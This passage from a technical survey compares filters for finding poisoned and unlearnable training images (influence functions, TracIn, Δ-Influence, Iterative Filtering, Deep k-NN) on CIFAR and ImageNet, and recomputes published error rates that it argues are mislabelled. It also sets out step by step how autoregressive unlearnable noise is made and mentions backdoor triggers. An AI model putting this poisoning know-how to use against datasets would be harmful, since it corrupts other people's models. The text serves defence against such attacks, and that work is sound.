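The last factor is the direction in which the training image pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a shift in the weights, which is larger where the loss surface is flat. The first factor measures how sensitive the test image's loss is to that shift. For example, if a network has a single weight, a Hessian of 2, a training gradient of −0.4 and a test gradient of −0.5, the influence is −0.1. Upweighting the training image by ε = 0.01 would lower the test loss by 0.001. Leaving the image out of a dataset of n images corresponds to ε = −1/n.

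The derivation assumes that the loss surface is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, and the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) warns that influence functions poorly capture how modern networks depend on their data. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has over 100 trillion entries and can only be approximated.

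### Gradient tracing and Shapley-type averages

Gradient tracing avoids the Hessian by following the training itself. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced the method, called TracIn. Its checkpoint version saves the network at several points in training and adds up

$$\sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_t)$$

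where θ_t are the weights at checkpoint t, η_t is the size of the training steps there and b is the number of images per step. The score is positive if learning the training image also lowers the test image's loss. In a CIFAR-10 test with mislabelled images, the first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of them, while two other influence methods found less than half. But a wrong label usually causes a high loss, and unlearnable examples are correctly labelled and easy to fit.

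A third approach trains many networks on random subsets of the data and measures how much adding an image to a subset changes a prediction on average. If every subset size is equally likely, this average is the Shapley value from game theory. Computing it exactly takes 2^N trained networks for N images. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, reduce this number by assuming that only k images matter for the prediction. They train about c × k × log₂N networks, where c is a constant, and use regression to find the k images.

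### Results on other kinds of poison

Lin and colleagues hid 20 images with a backdoor trigger among about 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and computed influence functions for predictions on triggered test images. Only 2 of the 20 poisoned images were among the 190 images with the highest scores. This is far better than chance, which would give fewer than one on average, but it is useless for cleaning the data.

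A better approximation of influence would not have helped much. Lin and colleagues also retrained the network 39 times, leaving out a different image each time, and measured the change in loss. Removing many of the poisons changed the loss almost as little as removing clean images. Their own subset method caught 58.8% of the poisons, and 95.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned. With c = 8, it required training roughly 2,500 networks.

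Influence estimates can fail even on a deliberately easy problem. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trained networks on 10,000 frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks classified every new zero as an airplane. Networks trained without the 150 zeros classified zeros almost at random, so the added images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the standard estimators consistently ranked the added zeros among the five most influential images, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

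The cause was the size of the gradients. The networks fitted the zeros so easily that the losses on them were often several orders of magnitude smaller than on the other images. Small losses give small gradients, and every estimator multiplies by the training image's gradient or a closely related quantity. Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected this by dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Normalised gradient tracing ranked the zeros far higher, and against several real backdoor and targeted attacks it often found all the poisons without flagging a clean image.

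*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) also reports a positive result at higher poison ratios, with 5% to 20% of the data used to fine-tune text summarisation models poisoned. At 10%, the poisoned texts were concentrated among the highest influence scores, although the method also checked the behaviour of the top candidates before flagging them. These poisons visibly changed the output by making the models summarise in unwanted ways, whereas an unlearnable example mostly prevents the network from learning something it should have learned.

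### Δ-Influence

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one test image that the poisoned network misclassifies because of the attack. It looks for training images whose influence collapses when the test image and its label change, rather than ranking training images by their influence on the original test image.

1. Compute the influence of every training image on the affected test image, using the label that the network predicts for it.
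2. Give the test image a random new label and alter the picture, for instance by blurring or rotating it.
3. Compute all the influences again and record how much each one changed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other labels and alterations.
5. Flag a training image if its influence falls by more than a set amount in nearly all the repetitions.

A poisoned image supports the attacker's label, so changing the label should reliably lower the image's influence. A clean image's influence should change less, or in no consistent direction. Li and colleagues print the influence formula with the minus sign used above, but their description fits the opposite sign, where a high score means the image supports the prediction. With the printed sign, the scores of poisoned images would rise in step 3, so anyone reimplementing the method would flag the wrong images.

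The tests used a ResNet-18 and three attacks: a faint trigger spread over the whole image (the frequency trigger), a visible patch, and Witches' Brew, the targeted attack with correctly labelled poisons. The table gives percentages. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. The false-alarm rates and half total errors are approximate because they are calculated from the published catch rates, precisions and numbers of poisons. The last column applies the same calculation to the ordinary influence estimate that Δ-Influence builds on.

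| Dataset and attack | Poison ratio | Catch rate | Precision | False-alarm rate | Half total error | Half total error, ordinary influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency | 1 | 100 | 13.3 | 7 | 3 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 1 | 99.1 | 17.6 | 5 | 3 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 1 | 19.4 | 3.3 | 6 | 43 | 52 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency | 0.25 | 100 | 2.9 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 0.7 | 96.9 | 37.3 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
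| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.25 | 62.4 | 2.1 | 7 | 22 | 41 |

The low precision is mostly due to the tiny poison ratios. At the error rates in the first row, precision would be about 96% if 60% of the images were poisoned. The half total errors for the two triggers are very low, but Li and colleagues tuned the thresholds on validation data, which a defender facing an unknown attack may not have.

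Witches' Brew is the closest of the three attacks to unlearnable data because its poisons keep their correct labels, but Δ-Influence performs worst on it. Li and colleagues still count this as a success because retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack. On CIFAR-10, removing the 19.4% of poisons that the filter caught was enough, while removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack working every time. A filter for unlearnable examples cannot rely on finding a few decisive images, because a model can still learn the shortcut if many of the other poisoned images remain.

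### Why unlearnable examples should be harder

Nobody appears to have measured influence scores on a mixture of clean and unlearnable images, so the obstacles below are inferred from the formulas and from related experiments.

The first obstacle is that a poisoned image has a very small gradient, and therefore a small influence score, once the network has learned the shortcut. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) reported almost zero gradients throughout training for one kind of error-minimising change to text.

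Flagging the images with the smallest gradients would not separate poisoned images from clean ones, because the network eventually fits most clean images closely too. The gap between the two groups should be wider early in training, but gradient size then mainly measures learning speed, which Iterative Filtering already uses. The gap also depends on the network being trained normally. Fu and colleagues found that under adversarial training with large enough perturbations, the loss on error-minimising images followed the same curve as the loss on clean ones.

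Redundancy among the poisoned images is a problem even with a perfect estimator. At a poison ratio of 20%, CIFAR-10 contains 10,000 poisoned images, about 1,000 per class. If one poisoned frog is removed, the network can still learn the frog noise from the other 999 or so. Lin and colleagues saw the same effect in a dataset with only 50 triggered images, where they could discard up to half of the training data at random without weakening the backdoor.

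Shapley-type averages partly avoid this because they include small subsets, in which a single image matters more. But they divide the total effect among all the images that share it. If the shortcut raised accuracy on poisoned images by 80 percentage points and 10,000 images contributed equally, each would be credited with 0.008 points. Lin and colleagues' method for reducing the computation is no help here either, because it assumes that few images matter. With k = 10,000 and c = 8, their formula requires about 1.25 million trained networks, 25 times the number of images.

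Scoring whole groups of images would reduce the redundancy. *UTrace* (2024) scores the contributors to a shared dataset instead of individual examples, and its gradient-based scores identified the responsible contributors in most of the attacks tested. A defender who knows which website or user supplied each image could try the same on unlearnable data. The method would not help with a collection that isn't grouped by source.

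### No single prediction to trace

Δ-Influence also needs a test image that the poisons caused the network to misclassify, and unlearnable examples don't target any particular test image. If a network fails to recognise a clean image of a frog because it never learned what frogs look like, no particular training image caused the error.

The defender could instead use a known poisoned training image as the target. Li and colleagues tried this against the Witches' Brew attack. The catch rate rose from 62.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-100, but fell from 19.4% to 8.4% on CIFAR-10, where the attack still succeeded. They expect the approach to work when training and test images carry the same pattern. It might therefore work better on class-wise noise than on sample-wise noise, if the defender has already found one poisoned image.

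The other option is to score each training image by its usefulness on a set of trusted clean images, then discard a fixed number with the lowest scores. *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (2024) describes this as the usual approach in data valuation. *LAVA* (2023) tested this kind of filter on backdoors, feature collision, noisy images, wrong labels and irrelevant images, but not on unlearnable examples.

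The trusted images must not come from the same mixture, because noise in them could make poisoned training images look especially useful.

Even with a trusted set, most unlearnable examples would look useless rather than harmful. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu and colleagues trained a network on only 40% of CIFAR-10, all of it clean, and reached 88.56% accuracy. Adding the remaining 60% as poisoned images made almost no difference. A single clean image also adds almost nothing when thousands of similar ones are present, so clean and poisoned images may have very similar influence scores.

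Some noise actively harms the model and should be easier to find with influence estimates. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a network trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy, and that adding the paper's unlearnable examples to the training data lowered this to 69.68%.

### Looking for gradients that do not help

The best evidence for a gradient-based filter comes from Liu and colleagues' measurements of gradient directions. They trained a ResNet-18 on fully poisoned CIFAR-10. For each batch of images, they computed the average gradient with and without the noise, then took the cosine similarity between the two. A similarity of 0 means the gradients are perpendicular. The table gives the average similarity for selected epochs.

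| Epoch | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Synthetic separable | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.87 | −0.09 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

The gradients were nearly perpendicular by epoch 10 for all eight kinds of noise in the experiment. They were already nearly perpendicular in the first two epochs with error-minimising noise, but stayed almost identical through epoch 4 with autoregressive noise.

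If clean and poisoned gradients are exactly perpendicular on average, one small training step changes the average loss on clean images by

$$\Delta L_c=-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla_\theta L_c\|^2$$

where η is the step size, α is the poison ratio and ∇L_c is the average clean gradient. Only the clean share of the data lowers the clean loss. In terms of gradient tracing, poisoned images have an average score of zero on clean images, while clean training images have a positive average score. A filter could therefore flag images with scores near zero, whereas influence-based filters for other attacks look for large ones.

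Such a filter would first need a trusted clean set with images from every class. *SAGE*, a cleaning method for targeted and backdoor attacks, assumes a class-balanced clean set and some verified poisoned images. The defender would train on the mixture, save several early checkpoints and compare each training image's gradient with the average gradient of the trusted images in its class. Dividing each gradient by its length, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, would stop small losses from dominating the result. It may be better to do this separately for each layer, because in one of their experiments the first and last layers contained only 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length.

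The trusted set would not have to be large. In a network trained on clean CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.10 to 0.20 between the gradients of two clean images of the same class. If the similarity were 0.15 for every pair and all gradients had the same length, a clean image's gradient would have a similarity of about 0.31 with the average gradient of ten other clean images from its class, and 0.37 with the average of 50. A filter could then separate poisoned images from clean ones if the poisoned images' similarities stayed close to zero and individual images did not vary too much.

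The variation between individual images is unknown because the table's measurements are averaged over batches and then over a whole epoch. Positive and negative values can cancel, so individual images may differ widely even when their average is near zero. The networks had also trained only on poisoned images, so they fitted the noisy versions well and the clean versions badly. A network trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images learns to fit both. Once it fits a clean image closely, that image's small remaining gradient may no longer point in the direction the trusted images share, and the filter would then flag the image as poisoned.

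The defender would therefore need checkpoints at which the network has learned the noise but not yet the pictures. For error-minimising noise, the first epoch or two might be enough. The gradients for autoregressive noise only began to separate in the fifth epoch, by which time a network trained on a mostly clean mixture could already recognise many of the pictures.

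## How do the filters compare as the poison ratio rises from 20% to 80%?

Iterative Filtering improves greatly as the poison ratio rises, Deep k-NN mostly does best in the middle of the range, and TeCo stays close to chance throughout. These results come from a single experiment by Yu, Zheng and colleagues, which is apparently the only one to run several filters on the same mixtures of clean and unlearnable images, though it did not include influence estimates. The published error rates also appear to be mislabelled. With the labels corrected, Iterative Filtering looks much worse at a 20% ratio on CIFAR-10 than the published rates suggest, catching only about 17% of the images with error-minimising noise.

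### The published results

Yu, Zheng and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They tested all five of their perturbations on CIFAR-10, but only error-minimising, one-pixel and synthetic separable noise on the other two datasets. Nobody had published a filter for this task before, so they reimplemented Deep k-NN and TeCo as baselines.

The table gives the published half total error on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over the five perturbations.

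| Filter | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% | All ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 44.1 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| TeCo | 49.8 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.1 |
| Iterative Filtering | 30.7 | 16.4 | 13.4 | 9.5 | 17.5 |

Yu, Zheng and colleagues conclude that Iterative Filtering identifies unlearnable examples successfully, particularly above a 20% poison ratio, and fails mainly on autoregressive noise. They describe TeCo as a complete failure. They judge that Deep k-NN works when the numbers of clean and poisoned images are well balanced but fails when poisoned images greatly outnumber clean ones.

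The paper prints the same averages for both 100-class datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet: 37.4% for Deep k-NN, 49.3% for TeCo and 7.9% for Iterative Filtering. These match the individual ImageNet results, but the individual CIFAR-100 results average 29.6%, 50.3% and 14.2%, respectively. Iterative Filtering's lead over Deep k-NN on CIFAR-100 is therefore about 15 percentage points, rather than the 30 calculated from the printed averages.

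### Why the error rates appear to be mislabelled

The error rates have a more serious problem than the averages. For Iterative Filtering on autoregressive noise at a 20% ratio, the paper reports a false-alarm rate ("FAR") of 78.0% and an accuracy of 78.7%. These figures cannot both be right, because four fifths of the images are clean, and a filter that wrongly flagged 78% of them could not have an accuracy above 38%.

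The numbers do fit together if the two rates are shares of the images that the filter flagged or passed, and not shares of the clean or poisoned images. Let q be the share of all images that the filter flags, F the share of flagged images that are clean, and P the share of passed images that are poisoned. Then

$$1-\text{accuracy}=qF+(1-q)P$$

$$\text{poison ratio}=q(1-F)+(1-q)P$$

The first equation gives q. The second is a check, because the poison ratio is already known.

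The paper reports that Deep k-NN has an accuracy of 47.7%, a "FAR" of 3.8% and a miss rate ("FRR") of 73.4% on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise at a 20% poison ratio.

1. Under the paper's own definitions, accuracy would be 0.2 × 0.266 + 0.8 × 0.962, or 82%, which is far from 47.7%.
2. Now let F be the "FRR" and P the "FAR". The first equation becomes 0.523 = 0.734q + 0.038(1 − q), so q = 0.485 / 0.696 = 0.697. The filter flags about 70% of the dataset.
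3. The second equation gives a poison ratio of 0.697 × 0.266 + 0.303 × 0.038 = 0.197, close to the stated 20%.
4. The flagged poisoned images are 0.697 × 0.266 = 18.5% of the dataset. Dividing by 19.7% gives a catch rate of 94%.
5. The flagged clean images are 0.697 × 0.734 = 51.2% of the dataset. Dividing by the clean share, 80.3%, gives a false-alarm rate of 64%.

Swapping F and P in step 2 would give a poison ratio of 80%, so the check also shows which rate is F and which is P. TeCo's results fit the same assignment, but Iterative Filtering's fit the reverse, with "FAR" as F and "FRR" as P. The code probably divided the counts by the wrong totals and, when scoring the baselines, treated clean images as the class to be detected. The baselines' numbers would also fit without the swap if somebody had reversed their poison ratios, printing 20% for 80%, but nothing else in the paper suggests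 this.

Of the paper's 132 results (three filters on 44 mixtures), 129 are consistent with this reading. The three exceptions are all for Deep k-NN on one-pixel noise. The CIFAR-10 results labelled 60% and 80% imply poison ratios of 40% and 60%, and the CIFAR-100 result labelled 60% implies 40%. These three results may come from other mixtures, so the tables below leave them out.

### Error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10

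The following table gives catch rates, false-alarm rates and corrected half total errors, all calculated from the published figures. Rounding in those figures can shift the results by a point or two. The last column is P, the poisoned share of the images that the filter passes. Where F and P are less than ten points apart, accuracy hardly depends on q, so q comes from the stated poison ratio rather than from accuracy. All values are percentages.

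| Poison ratio | Filter | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Half total error, published | Half total error, corrected | Poison left in passed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Deep k-NN | 94 | 64 | 38.6 | 35 | 3.8 |
| | TeCo | 53 | 51 | 49.5 | 49 | 19.5 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 17 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 42 | 17.1 |
| 40 | Deep k-NN | 97 | 48 | 23.1 | 25 | 3.3 |
| | TeCo | 51 | 51 | 50.3 | 50 | 40.3 |
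| | Iterative Filtering | 72 | under 0.1 | 7.9 | 14 | 15.6 |
| 60 | Deep k-NN | 83 | 38 | 26.4 | 28 | 29.5 |
| | TeCo | 54 | 53 | 49.7 | 50 | 59.6 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 97 | 6 | 4.0 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 80 | Deep k-NN | 37 | 32 | 48.1 | 47 | 78.7 |
| | TeCo | 52 | 51 | 49.8 | 50 | 79.8 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 99.8 | 9 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.9 |

At a 20% ratio, the correction reverses the ranking. Iterative Filtering's half total error rises from 11.4% to about 42%, which is worse than Deep k-NN's 35%. The 17% catch rate is the least certain number in the table because it depends on a difference of only 0.4 points between two rounded figures. Rounding allows a range of about 13% to 21%, and calculating q from the poison ratio gives 18%.

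Deep k-NN's lead at 20% has little practical value. In a dataset of 50,000 images, it flags about 25,600 clean images to catch 9,400 poisoned ones. The trainer would keep only 15,000 images, although few of those would be poisoned. Iterative Filtering, by contrast, flags too few images. It flags about 1,700 poisoned images and 100 clean ones, so the poisoned share of the data only falls from 20% to 17%.

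Iterative Filtering is clearly better at poison ratios of 40% and above. At 40% it misses more than a quarter of the poisoned images but flags almost no clean ones. At 60% it catches nearly all the poisoned images, and its false-alarm rate rises to 6%. At 80% that rate reaches 9%, but so few images are clean that only about 860 in a dataset of 50,000 are wrongly flagged.

At an 80% poison ratio, Deep k-NN is hardly better than selecting images at random. Of the images it passes, 78.7% are poisoned, compared with 80% in the original data.

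### The other perturbations

The next table gives the results for the other four perturbations on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the catch rate, then the false-alarm rate, in per cent. TeCo is missing because its two rates stay within a few points of each other for every perturbation.

| Noise | Filter | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel | Deep k-NN | 97 / 66 | 80 / 51 | – | – |
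| | Iterative Filtering | 58 / 0.7 | 83 / 0.3 | 94 / 3 | 95 / 0.4 |
| Synthetic separable | Deep k-NN | 79 / 72 | 91 / 54 | 60 / 41 | 78 / 35 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 7 / 3 | 52 / 1 | 94 / 6 | 98 / 13 |
| Robust error-minimising | Deep k-NN | 78 / 72 | 75 / 54 | 81 / 50 | 57 / 35 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 2 / 1 | 58 / 2 | 93 / 26 | 98 / 38 |
| Autoregressive | Deep k-NN | 71 / 70 | 73 / 69 | 0 / 0 | 49 / 49 |
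| | Iterative Filtering | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0.4 | 98 / 82 |

At a 20% poison ratio, Iterative Filtering detects only one-pixel noise reasonably well, catching 58% of those images with hardly any false alarms. It flags almost none of the images with synthetic separable, robust error-minimising or autoregressive noise, and its half total error is 48% to 50% for all three.

A high catch rate can be misleading. At an 80% poison ratio, Iterative Filtering catches 98% of images poisoned with robust error-minimising noise, but it also flags 38% of the clean ones. The published half total error is 11.1%, while the corrected figure is about 20%.

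The correction matters most for autoregressive noise. At a 60% ratio, Iterative Filtering appears to detect some of this noise, judging by its published half total error of 36.9%, but it flags only about 1% of the dataset. At 80%, it flags about 95% of the dataset, including most of the clean images, and the half total error is 42%, not 21.7%. Deep k-NN does no better, and at a 60% ratio it seems to flag nothing.

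Iterative Filtering's half total error on CIFAR-10 averages about 24% over all 20 mixtures, compared with the published 17.5%. As the poison ratio rises from 20% to 80%, the average falls from 42% to 24%, 16% and then 15%. The correction hardly affects Deep k-NN, which averages 39% over its 18 usable results. Iterative Filtering is still the best of the three overall, but most of its advantage comes from mixtures in which at least 40% of the images are poisoned.

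Deep k-NN's results only partly fit the explanation about balance, and they depend on the type of noise as well as the poison ratio. Its half total error is lowest at 40% and 60% on error-minimising noise, but at 80% on synthetic separable noise, where it is about 28%.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The next table covers the two 100-class datasets in the same format.

| Dataset and noise | Filter | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
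|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, error-minimising | Deep k-NN | 78 / 54 | 98 / 44 | 98 / 22 | 31 / 12 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 17 / 3 | 86 / 3 | 99 / 6 | 99.6 / 11 |
| CIFAR-100, one-pixel | Deep k-NN | 81 / 57 | 95 / 47 | – | 68 / 15 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 11 / 2 | 79 / 2 | 88 / 2 | 97 / 8 |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic separable | Deep k-NN | 65 / 59 | 93 / 51 | 96 / 31 | 68 / 14 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 1 / 1 | 54 / 5 | 94 / 10 | 98 / 6 |
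| ImageNet, error-minimising | Deep k-NN | 64 / 64 | 64 / 64 | 64 / 64 | 64 / 63 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 94 / 7 | 98 / 8 | 99.9 / 10 | 99.8 / 13 |
| ImageNet, one-pixel | Deep k-NN | 68 / 64 | 86 / 57 | 87 / 36 | 80 / 19 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 79 / 7 | 93 / 9 | 96 / 7 | 98 / 19 |
| ImageNet, synthetic separable | Deep k-NN | 89 / 60 | 97 / 50 | 98 / 32 | 34 / 11 |
| | Iterative Filtering | 62 / 5 | 98 / 12 | 98 / 7 | 99 / 13 |

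On CIFAR-100, Iterative Filtering again misses most of the poison at a 20% poison ratio and works well from 60% upwards. Deep k-NN has its best result on this dataset at 60%, where it catches 98% of the error-minimising images with a false-alarm rate of 22%. This gives a half total error of about 12%, compared with about 4% for Iterative Filtering at the same ratio.

A small share of poison is usually hard to find, but ImageNet is the exception. Iterative Filtering catches 94% of the error-minimising images there even at a 20% ratio. The correction helps here, lowering the half total error from 12.6% to about 6.5%. The filter also catches 79% of the one-pixel images and 62% of the synthetic separable ones.

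Nobody has tested why ImageNet is easier. The number of classes cannot fully explain it, since CIFAR-100 has just as many. ImageNet photographs are larger and more detailed, so a network may take longer to learn what they show while still learning the noise quickly. That would widen the difference in learning speed that Iterative Filtering relies on. If so, the weak CIFAR results at 20% may be too pessimistic for ordinary photographs, but one dataset and three kinds of noise are not enough to be confident.

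Deep k-NN does no better than chance against error-minimising noise on ImageNet, flagging about 64% of both clean and poisoned images at every ratio. TeCo does slightly better than chance on ImageNet with synthetic separable noise, but its half total error, between 44% and 47%, is still far too high to be useful.

### How Deep k-NN's vote may have become a flag

Deep k-NN removed at most 4.3% of the clean images in the tests by Peri and colleagues, but it flagged 64% of the clean images in the experiment by Yu, Zheng and colleagues when 20% of the data was poisoned with error-minimising noise.

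Yu, Zheng and colleagues do not state how they used the neighbours' vote to decide which images to flag. The corrected rates suggest that they reversed the usual rule and flagged images whose labels agree with those of their neighbours. This would make sense if they trained the feature extractor on the mixture, because poisoned images of the same class should then cluster.

The false alarms support this reading. On CIFAR-100 with error-minimising noise, the share of clean images flagged falls from 54% to 12% as the poison ratio rises from 20% to 80%. A network with fewer clean images to learn from should be worse at grouping them by class, so a smaller share of them would agree with their neighbours. Under the usual rule, these figures would mean that clean images agree with their neighbours more often as they become scarcer, which is hard to believe.

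If Yu, Zheng and colleagues did reverse the rule, Deep k-NN in its original form would have done worse than chance, discarding a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. Reversing every flag turns a half total error of x into 100% − x, so the original rule's error for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 would have been about 65%, 75%, 72% and 53% at the four ratios.

The results at 80% don't fit as well. Only 37% of the error-minimising images in CIFAR-10 would then agree with their neighbours, even though the network sees the most poison at this ratio. A different k, or a different way of training the feature extractor, might explain the drop. Anyone using Deep k-NN as a baseline for unlearnable examples should probably test both versions of the rule.

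### What the correction does to the case for early stopping

The ablation experiment on Iterative Filtering reports the same faulty half total errors. It doesn't list "FAR" and "FRR" separately, but accuracy and the poison ratio still bound the true half total error.

At a 40% ratio with error-minimising noise, the version without early stopping is 96.5% accurate, so it misclassifies 3.5% of the images. If all the misclassified images are clean, the false-alarm rate is 3.5 / 0.6 = 5.8% and the half total error is 2.9%. If they are all poisoned, the miss rate is 3.5 / 0.4 = 8.8% and the half total error is 4.4%. Both half total errors are far below the full filter's 14%.

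At a 60% poison ratio, the order reverses and the full filter does better than the version without early stopping. The full filter's half total error is about 4%. Without early stopping, accuracy is 88.9%, so the half total error must be between 9% and 14%, and the published value of 5.8% is impossible at that accuracy. At 80%, the full filter is ahead again, as the half total error without early stopping is at least 5.9%.

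The published averages differ by only 0.3 percentage points, so they do not show these large and opposite effects. Longer training might well also raise the 17% catch rate at a 20% poison ratio, but a defender who does not know the ratio would have trouble choosing when to stop.

### Later tests

No later paper appears to have repeated the comparison on unlearnable examples. *SAGE*, from October 2026, uses Deep k-NN as a baseline, but it tests targeted attacks, with only 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and 250 in Tiny ImageNet. It averages its results over 20 runs, which Yu, Zheng and colleagues do not report doing.

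The edge-pixel detector from Li et al. (2025) sorts individual images, but only by whether they have been altered by convolution. It uses the total brightness along each edge of an image, because convolution tends to darken the edges. The detector is a linear classifier that must first be trained on labelled examples.

Its test sets each contain 50,000 images, divided equally among six kinds of perturbation, three of them made by convolution. Accuracy is between 87.6% and 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and about 99.9% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. Because half of the images are convolution-based, these accuracies correspond to half total errors of about 9% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on the ImageNet subset. However, the test sets seem to contain no clean images, and the share of convolution-based images is always 50%. Some sets include error-minimising and autoregressive images, but only as images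 that the detector should pass.

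## Why do autoregressive perturbations escape the filters?

Autoregressive perturbations probably escape Iterative Filtering because a network learns much about the pictures before it learns the noise, and the filter works only if the network learns the noise first. Nobody has measured which comes first in a mixture of clean and autoregressive images, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Yu, Zheng and colleagues instead say the perturbations escape because the noise is complex and a linear classifier cannot sort it by class. That may be part of the answer, but their filter uses a deep network, which can recognise the noise.

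### Making the noise

An autoregressive process computes each new value from the values before it. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use such a process to fill a grid of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, the steps are:

1. Take an empty grid of 36 by 36 cells and fill the first two rows and the first two columns with random values.
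2. Place a 3 × 3 window in the top left corner. Eight of its nine cells now have values. Multiply each value by its own coefficient, add up the results and write the sum in the ninth cell, at the bottom right.
3. Slide the window one cell to the right and repeat, row by row, until the grid is full.
4. Cut off the first four rows and columns, which removes the random start.
5. Do the same for the other two colour channels, each with its own coefficients. Scale the whole pattern to a Euclidean length of 1 and add it to the image.

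All images of a class share the same coefficients, but each gets a new random start, so the noise is sample-wise. Ten classes and three channels require 30 sets of eight coefficients. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues draw the coefficients at random and scale each set to sum to 1. They discard a set if the noise it generates grows without limit or nearly fits the rule of an earlier class. The search took about 11 hours on one processor, and the resulting sets also worked on two other ten-class datasets.

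A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with autoregressive noise added to every training image scored 11.75% on clean test images. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues halved the noise's L2 norm, accuracy rose only to 14.28%. With error-minimising noise, the same change raised accuracy from 26.94% to 48.07%.

### The matching filter

In one dimension, an autoregressive rule with coefficients 1.5 and −0.5 makes each value 1.5 times the previous one minus half of the one before that. Starting from 1 and 2, the sequence continues with 2.5 and 2.75. Starting from 4 and 1, it continues with −0.5 and −1.25. One sequence rises and the other falls, so their values look unrelated even though the same rule produces both.

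The filter (−0.5, 1.5, −1) shows that they do. It computes the value that the rule predicts and subtracts the actual one, so it returns zero at every position:

$$-0.5\times 1+1.5\times 2-1\times 2.5=0$$

$$-0.5\times 2+1.5\times 2.5-1\times 2.75=0$$

For an image, the matching filter is a 3 × 3 grid with the eight coefficients in their places and −1 in the bottom right corner.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used these filters to build a small network by hand, without training. The first layer applies the matching filter for each of ten classes and sets negative responses to zero. The second layer keeps the largest response of each filter. The third subtracts each of these values from 1, so the class whose filter returned zero everywhere gets the highest score. The network correctly classified all 50,000 test patterns, 5,000 per class, but these patterns were noise alone, with no image underneath.

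### Does linear separability explain the escape?

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the noise alone. It fitted only 39.58% of the autoregressive patterns, compared with 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 images and almost all the patterns of every other kind of noise they tested. Autoregressive noise is therefore a counterexample to the idea that unlearnable examples need linearly separable noise.

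The construction explains why a linear classifier does so badly. The random start is as likely to be positive as negative, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives another pattern that obeys the same rule. The patterns of a class therefore average out to zero. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixel values, so a pattern and its sign-reversed copy change a class's score by equal and opposite amounts. Some of the 39.58% is probably memorisation, as the classifier had 30,720 weights for 50,000 patterns.

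Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.0012 between pairs of autoregressive patterns of the same class, about a hundredth of the figure for error-minimising noise.

The table compares linear separability with the recalculated catch rates of Iterative Filtering on CIFAR-10. All values are percentages. The synthetic noise in the two middle columns was about 30% stronger than in the detection experiments.

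| Noise | Linear fit, noise alone | Linear fit, poisoned images | Catch rate, 20% poisoned | Catch rate, 60% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 100 | 100 | 17 | 97 |
| Robust error-minimising | 100 | 77.21 | 2 | 93 |
| Synthetic separable | 100 | 100 | 7 | 94 |
| One-pixel | 100 | 100 | 58 | 94 |
| Autoregressive | 39.58 | 53.97 | 2 | 2 |

The results at a 60% poison ratio fit the explanation, since the filter catches at least 93% of each separable kind of noise and almost none of the autoregressive images. At 20%, it also misses most of the noise that a linear classifier separates perfectly, so separability doesn't guarantee detection. The experiment includes only one inseparable kind, so some other property of that noise could also explain the results at 60%.

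The faintness of autoregressive noise is unlikely to explain why it escapes the filters. In the detection experiments, the synthetic separable noise had the same length, and the filter caught 94% of it at 60%.

### What a network learns from the noise

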